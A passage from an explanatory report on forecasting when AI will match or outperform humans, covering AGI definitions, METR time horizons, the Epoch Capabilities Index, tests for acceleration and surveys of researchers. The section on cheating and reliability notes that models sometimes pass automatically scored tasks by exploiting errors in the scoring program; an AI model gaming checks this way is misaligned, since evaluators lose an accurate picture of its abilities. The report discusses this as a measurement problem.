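# Predicting when AI will outperform humans, and whether progress will beat the historical trend

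## What is being predicted, and what counts as faster than the trend

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or outperforms humans across most intellectual work. For decades, people have predicted when it will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Today's forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, staff at companies that build AI, and small research groups like the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress mathematically. These forecasts range from 2027 to the next century.

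Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people forecasting different events under one name or attaching different conditions to their forecasts. The phrase "faster than the trend" is also ambiguous, because it covers two claims that need quite different evidence.

### Three meanings of "outperforms humans"

The weakest meaning of outperforming humans is getting a higher score on a test. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with checkable answers. A system can beat human experts on a benchmark without being able to do their job. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI partly through tests of this sort. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this definition too strict because it includes robotics, where progress lags, and too loose because it leaves out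 long stretches of independent work and new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A stronger meaning of outperforming humans is doing a whole job better than a professional does. Much of a job never appears in a problem set, such as working out what the client wanted, dropping an approach that has stopped working, or repairing last month's mistake. Two of the AI Futures Project's milestones are of this kind. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as the point where a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ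 the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

The group's model uses stricter definitions than these sentences. An automated coder must achieve by itself, with 5% of the company's computing power, what the company's human coders achieve today without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also match the "research taste" (skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them) of a team in which everyone is as good as the best member, and it gets 1% of the computing power. Both definitions compare AI with present-day humans, so the standard does not rise as people get better tools.

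The strongest meaning is nearly all tasks done better than experts do them. Three definitions aim at roughly this, and their wording matters:

- AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, word it, this exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to think of feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.
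- The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and forecasters, asks about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (at 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost at most five times the equivalent human labour. This wording comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where a footnote gives a different one, with top human performance as the bar.
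- The AI Futures Project's third milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In the model, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation, with a large technology company's resources behind it.

Suppose a system does every desk job better than nine in ten professionals, but costs three times their wages and cannot wire a house. It counts as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition. AI Impacts' definition excludes it, both because of its cost and because it can't do the wiring. The system also falls short of top-expert-dominating AI as that term is worded, since the top experts still outperform it, but it might well pass the model's test, which is about automating jobs. Three forecasters who agree on everything that will happen could therefore give three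 different years because they are using different definitions.

Grace and colleagues found that a question's wording can greatly change the forecasts. They asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. They point out that only the task question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs.

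The same term can have different definitions. AI Impacts has kept its definition of "high-level machine intelligence" since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so its own surveys are comparable. But *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces an older questionnaire in which the term only required a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Treating the two sets of results as a single series mixes forecasts of a machine that matches a typical worker with forecasts of one that outperforms everyone. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, tries to avoid this by comparing only forecasters with similar definitions, which centre on machines being able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

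People also use "timelines" to mean the time until different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, lists several: a system with certain abilities exists, AI affects the physical world, or human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. These events could be years apart.

### What a forecast consists of

A proper forecast spreads 100% of probability over the years in which the event might happen, with a share for "never". The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Few people can draw the cumulative curve from scratch, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on it, such as the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They then fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and averaged the curves.

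The median can be later than the most likely single year, because a technology can arrive much later than expected but only a little earlier. This caused some confusion over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that by publication the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for the takeoff it describes, though 2027 remained his most likely year. Readers who took the title for his median thought he had a median one year earlier than his actual one.

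Conditions are easier to overlook. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. It is tempting to read this as "even odds by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%. Without the condition, the total reaches 50% only around 2057, if one draws a straight line from the 2050 median to the panel's 75% mark in 2065. (This is rough, since it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast.)

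Lifland and colleagues make their forecasts "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This assumption can greatly change the probability a forecaster gives. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving next year if nobody slows down and 10% if the laboratories or governments do, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, which is below 50% even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed. In late 2026 a slowdown is a real possibility. The Indian Express (2026) reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagree. If a substantial slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to tell whether the conditional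 forecasts were right.

### What a reliable forecaster would look like

No single outcome can show that a probability was right. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have been sensible even if it doesn't happen. Judging forecasts therefore takes many of them. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance will happen, about 10% of those given 10%, and so on. Small samples reveal little about calibration, since if ten events are each given 70%, it is unremarkable for anywhere from five to nine to happen. If only 600 out of a thousand such events happened, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Someone who always quotes the historical average can be well calibrated but useless, so a good forecaster must also give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

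AGI, on any one definition, arrives only once, so forecasters can't build a track record on predicting it. They can build one only on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and hope that the skill carries over. Misses on these questions are still informative. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that in August 2026 even their boldest model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they inferred from new evidence in November. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about one time in twenty-five, so this could be bad luck. They think it more likely that something in the model was wrong, and they went looking for the error.

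### The outside view and the inside view

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the others', recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the education ministry never used the curriculum.

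The team had based its forecast on the details of its own plan, which Kahneman calls the inside view. The team also had access to the record of similar projects, the outside view, which would have given a far more accurate forecast.

The outside view is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which cases are similar. The AI Futures Project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, which suggests caution. It also uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has, which supports a few more years of rapid progress but not thirty. Moravec's prediction of 2010 belongs to a third group of cases, past AGI predictions. The inside-view reply is that no earlier technology could do the research on its own successor. That may be true and important, but every project team can find some such special feature in its own case, and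 the AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the numbers in its detailed model are intuitive guesses.

### What drives progress

The inside view starts from a short list of inputs. Training compute is the computation that a company spends on training a model. Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods, which get more capability out of the same training compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

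effective compute = training compute × software gains

If a company trains with four times last year's compute and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses effective compute as her measure of overall capability.

Software gains require research labour to think of improvements and write the code, and experiment compute to test them. AI can currently add to the labour far more readily than to the supply of chips, so helping researchers affects only some of the inputs that drive capability.

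Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add when measured in doublings per year. For example, effective compute might double four times a year, twice from training compute and twice from software. To double that pace to eight while training compute grows as before, software must supply six doublings a year, three times its old rate. If software had supplied two-thirds of the original growth, it would need to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate for a doubled pace of progress is in the same range, about 2.5 to 3. The labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, must be larger still because labour is only one input to software, so a company whose researchers work twice as fast would fall far short of doubling its pace of progress.

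### Exponential growth, and faster

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant. If an AI system can handle one-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The increases get larger each year, but the growth is still exponential because the doubling time remains four months. Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table gives the number of months needed, with the first doubling taking four months in every case.

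| Doublings | Task length | Constant doubling time | Each 10% shorter | Each half as long | Each 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 12.0 | 10.8 | 7.0 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 20.0 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 40.0 | 26.1 | 8.0 | 103.8 |

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which approaches eight months, at which point the formula gives an infinite quantity. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, this happens at month 40. Real quantities do not become infinite, so some limit outside the formula will take over first. Task length is a partial exception, because an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite task length. For that reason alone, the AI Futures Project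 expects the task-length trend to bend upwards eventually, even if AI does not speed up research.

After three doublings, constant growth and the 10% case are only about five weeks apart, which is less than the noise in real measurements. So by the time forecasters can distinguish the two curves from the data, the curves have already diverged much of the way.

### Two claims inside "faster than the trend"

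The first claim is that the recent slope is steeper than the long-run slope. Measurement can settle this claim about the past if the forecaster names the earlier period and the measure of progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

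The second claim is that the slope will steepen further because AI does the research. No curve fitted to past scores can establish this, because the claim is about the future and about a mechanism.

People can believe that AI progress has recently sped up without expecting it to speed up in the future, or the reverse. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown well above its pace before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again. It predicts this because companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and cannot keep doing so once it takes a sizeable share of their compute. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation for the recent speed-up, which he saw as mostly a one-off, and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He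 still expected a lasting acceleration later, when AI would dramatically speed up research.

The first claim alone is enough to change the forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

The question of what caused the acceleration so far falls between the two claims. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra summarises in two parts. Progress must run, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the work rather than more compute or other inputs. The first part puts a number on the first claim. The second part is closer to the second claim but doesn't establish it, because AI could have produced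 today's faster pace without being able to raise it again. Cotra explains that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. For the pace to rise further, the uplift must grow faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

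## Evidence from measured capability trends

Most of the argument that AI progress has recently sped up rests on two measures. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take humans. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both have grown faster since about 2024. Forecasters extend these trends to guess when AI will do months or years of work by itself. Those forecasts are much less certain than the measured trends, because by early 2026 METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models.

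### How METR gets a time horizon

A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the AI system to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work.

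According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For attempts of one hour and four hours, this is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) If nobody has finished a task, an expert estimates how long it should take. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

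The AI system then attempts each task several times with much the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to that fall:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are numbers that METR fits to each model's observed passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

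The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6, which makes the curve shallower.

A model that completes two-hour tasks "half the time" may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. When METR looked at OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

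### The series, and why the starting year matters

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a constant doubling time makes a straight line. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last row, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a press report on METR's test. The right-hand column is calculated from the rows.

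| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | not measurable |

A single line fitted to the whole series gives a doubling time between that of the slow early period and that of the faster recent one. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite and found doubling times of 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had earlier estimated about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Most later estimates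 are near four months.

If growth had been steadily exponential since 2019, the starting year would have little effect on the estimated doubling time, apart from noise. It has a large effect, which is decent evidence that the slope changed. The shortest window still may not give the best estimate, because a line from 2024 rests on fewer models and depends heavily on the newest ones, which METR measures worst. Starting the line where the chart appears to bend could also bias the estimate. The corrected doubling time should be slightly longer than 89 days, because METR later fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

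### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's measure covers a narrow range of work, so a broader one is useful. A single benchmark is poorly suited to this because it saturates, meaning that once a model gets nearly every question right, further progress hardly raises its score. On a logistic curve, a gain in ability that raises one score from 50% to 73% raises another from 98% to only 99.3%. Scores on an old benchmark can therefore level off while models are improving as fast as ever.

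The ECI gets round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles what an examination board does when pupils sit different papers with some questions in common. Epoch AI spells out the mathematics for a similar index of its own, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together gives every model an ability score, including models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so it makes sense to talk of points gained per year but not of one model being 15% more capable than another.

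Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. The faster rate seems to have held since. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures.

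Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two measures. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, fifteen points a year means a doubling every four months, and eight points a year means one every seven and a half months. These are very close to METR's recent and long-run figures, respectively. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from the same models and both measures include programming, but it still makes it unlikely that the speed-up results only from METR's choice of tasks.

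### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence that the trend has bent. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indices that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

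The researchers tried eight curves on each measure. One was a single straight line. Two allowed a break, one by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and the other by placing a single break wherever it best fitted the data. The other five bent upwards, each more sharply than the last, up to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off (January 2024 for METR's horizons), predicted what came after and recorded the error, then added the next observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. The broad conclusions held when they dropped single observations to see whether the best curve changed, and when they prepared the data in four different ways, for instance using only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases.

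The pair of lines fit the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index best overall, and clearly better than the single straight line. In that fit, reasoning models start from a higher level and then improve two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The choice between them matters a lot for forecasting, because the pair of lines implies a new constant pace, while the curves imply that the pace is still rising.

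WeirdML was the exception, since a single line fit its data better than a line with a bend. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not aimed at this kind of work. The data also include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend reliably. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take people, and likewise finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, those times are estimates from language models rather than measurements of people, and its author concedes that there is "no ground truth" to check against. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, but it fits the idea that AI progress speeds up most where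 companies concentrate their training.

### A one-time step or a new slope

Epoch AI found that AI capabilities jumped when models learned to reason, then grew faster than before. A single improvement would have caused the jump but left the later growth rate unchanged. It is harder to rule out a temporary acceleration lasting two or three years. At about the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began to spend much more on reinforcement learning and let models use more computation per answer, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes. If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, growth will slow as companies run out of room to expand it, and slower growth in compute would slow progress further.

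Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. Greenblatt had thought it reasonably plausible that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would lead to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. The ECI figures through the autumn don't show the slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026, nor do they show much further acceleration. However, Anthropic's internal version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to METR's review of the company, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

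Even a temporary speed-up would permanently bring forecast dates forward. Two years of doubling every four months is six doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old seven-month pace. If growth then returned to the old pace, every later milestone would still arrive about a year and a half earlier than under the old trend. The best current reading is that the faster trend is real and roughly two years old, so the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb about the age of trends implies that it will last about two more.

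### Extending the line to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, which must grow 167-fold, or double about 7.4 times, to reach 2,000. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030, 52 months after February 2026. If it doubles every four months, it would take about 30 months, until the summer of 2028. If it doubles every 89 days, it would take 22 months, until December 2027.

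The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows the months needed to reach 2,000 hours from the bottom, middle and top of that range.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 60 | 52 | 34 |
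| 131 days | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| 4 months | 34 | 30 | 20 |
| 89 days | 25 | 22 | 14 |

At the four-month pace, a twelvefold uncertainty about the model's horizon changes the date by little more than a year. Choosing a doubling time of 89 days rather than seven months changes it by two and a half years. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor matters even less, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If all of METR's horizons were twice as long as they should be, the milestone would come one doubling time later. So the objections that could most weaken the forecast are those in which the error grows as models improve.

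A 2,000-hour task in METR's sense would be something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's suite in early 2026 contained no task longer than 30 hours. The extrapolation therefore assumes that the trend continues unchanged from tasks of a day or two to tasks of a year, although nobody has tested AI systems or people in this way over that range.

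### Few long tasks and noisy timings

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took humans 16 hours or more when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert gives the resulting confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the other lengths.

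Alexander Barry, a researcher at METR, checked how much the results depend on such choices (METR, 2026). Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of problems that involve optimising machine-learning code. On one of them, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry guesses that the model is simply good at optimisation.

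Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

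The human timings are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too long by chance, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

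Errors in the human times have probably not changed the estimated doubling time much so far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were far less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to its more capable people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

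### Cheating and reliability

A model can pass an automatically scored task without doing it, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review them, but someone must still decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves six legitimately and passes two by cheating. Its success rate is 80% if the cheats count as passes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if METR drops those two tasks. The choice can change the estimated time horizon a lot when the horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, because only a few tasks then determine it. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on this choice, and METR does not consider its figures for the model robust.

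In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that Claude Mythos Preview has not "broken" METR's chart because there is plenty of room left on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. He is right about the level of capability, since Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, against at least 16 hours at 50%. For work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, the 80% horizon is more useful, though it may still be too generous.

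Requiring higher reliability changes the predicted dates less than Marcus's argument suggests. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so requiring 80% delays the dates by a roughly fixed amount. A fourfold gap between the two horizons is two doublings, or eight months at the four-month pace. METR expects the same to hold at higher success rates but has not shown it, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If the 99% horizon grows more slowly, jobs that require that reliability will fall further and further behind the published trend.

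### Tasks that a program can mark

The more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. They have clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a particular company, and end in something a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences that METR acknowledges. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

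That conclusion goes too far. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also estimated horizons in other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends there, at very different levels, though often with less reliable data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten. So a model with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in some other job, while improving at a comparable rate.

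But automatic scoring may distort the slope as well. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and the easiest signal to produce comes from a program that checks the answer. Companies have therefore trained their models hardest on the kinds of task that are also easiest to use in benchmarks. Epoch AI makes this caveat about its own result, because the three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Progress on work without checkable answers may have sped up less, or not at all.

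Passing automatic tests is also easier than producing work that people will accept. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of AI-written fixes to real software, all of which had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half. In laboratories' own research, the tasks AI can complete are much shorter than on METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. Naam argues that this gap is widening. If so, ignoring it would make a forecast's slope wrong as well as its starting point.

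### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures deserve some caution because Faisal is relaying an article in The Information.

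They still allow a rough test of the competing trends. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, a seven-month doubling time predicts 24 hours by then, a four-month one about 40, and an 89-day one a little over 60. If a working week means 40 hours, the four-month trend was the closest. The comparison is loose because the suite changed and the earlier interval was wide, but the old long-run trend looks too slow.

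Cotra's experience supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 she forecast the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile about 40. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she already thought the forecast much too conservative. A 40-hour horizon in September would be at about her 80th percentile with months left in the year. If the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about May 2028, or around the end of 2029 if it doubled every seven months.

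Models did poorly on two open-ended tasks described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, as its own researchers do, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. These results cover only two kinds of task at one date, so there is not yet a trend for judgement to compare with the one for programming. But choosing what to test and recognising a good argument are a large part of research, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over research must assume that these abilities will also improve quickly.

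## Evidence from surveys, forecasters and researchers' judgement

No measured trend extends to AGI, so anyone who names a date has to use their own judgement about what the trends mean. AI researchers and experienced forecasters mostly expect AGI decades later than the heads of AI companies do. In most of their shorter-range forecasts that can now be checked, the researchers and forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. It is less clear how much this should change anyone's date for AGI.

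### Predictions up to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Turning old statements into dates took some guesswork, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or a deadline. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he chose only dates that someone had predicted or the midpoint of a range.

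Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet mistake, which Grace (2016) tracked down in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The data never recorded who was an expert. One column recorded how each person reached their prediction, and its label "expert authority" apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and lay people who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently treated the 62 entries with that label as the experts and the other 33 as the non-experts, so several people, including Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

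Armstrong then compared the groups again by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Predictions differ between groups, with people working on AGI the most optimistic, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. Their optimism doesn't mean they knew more. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still considers AI predictions potentially quite informative.

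After the correction, people in every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who names a date in that range today may have good evidence for it, but many people have done so without any.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has since asked much larger groups of researchers the same questions several times. The table gives the year in which their combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, first for machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and then for machines that can do every occupation. The task dates and the latest results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

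| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
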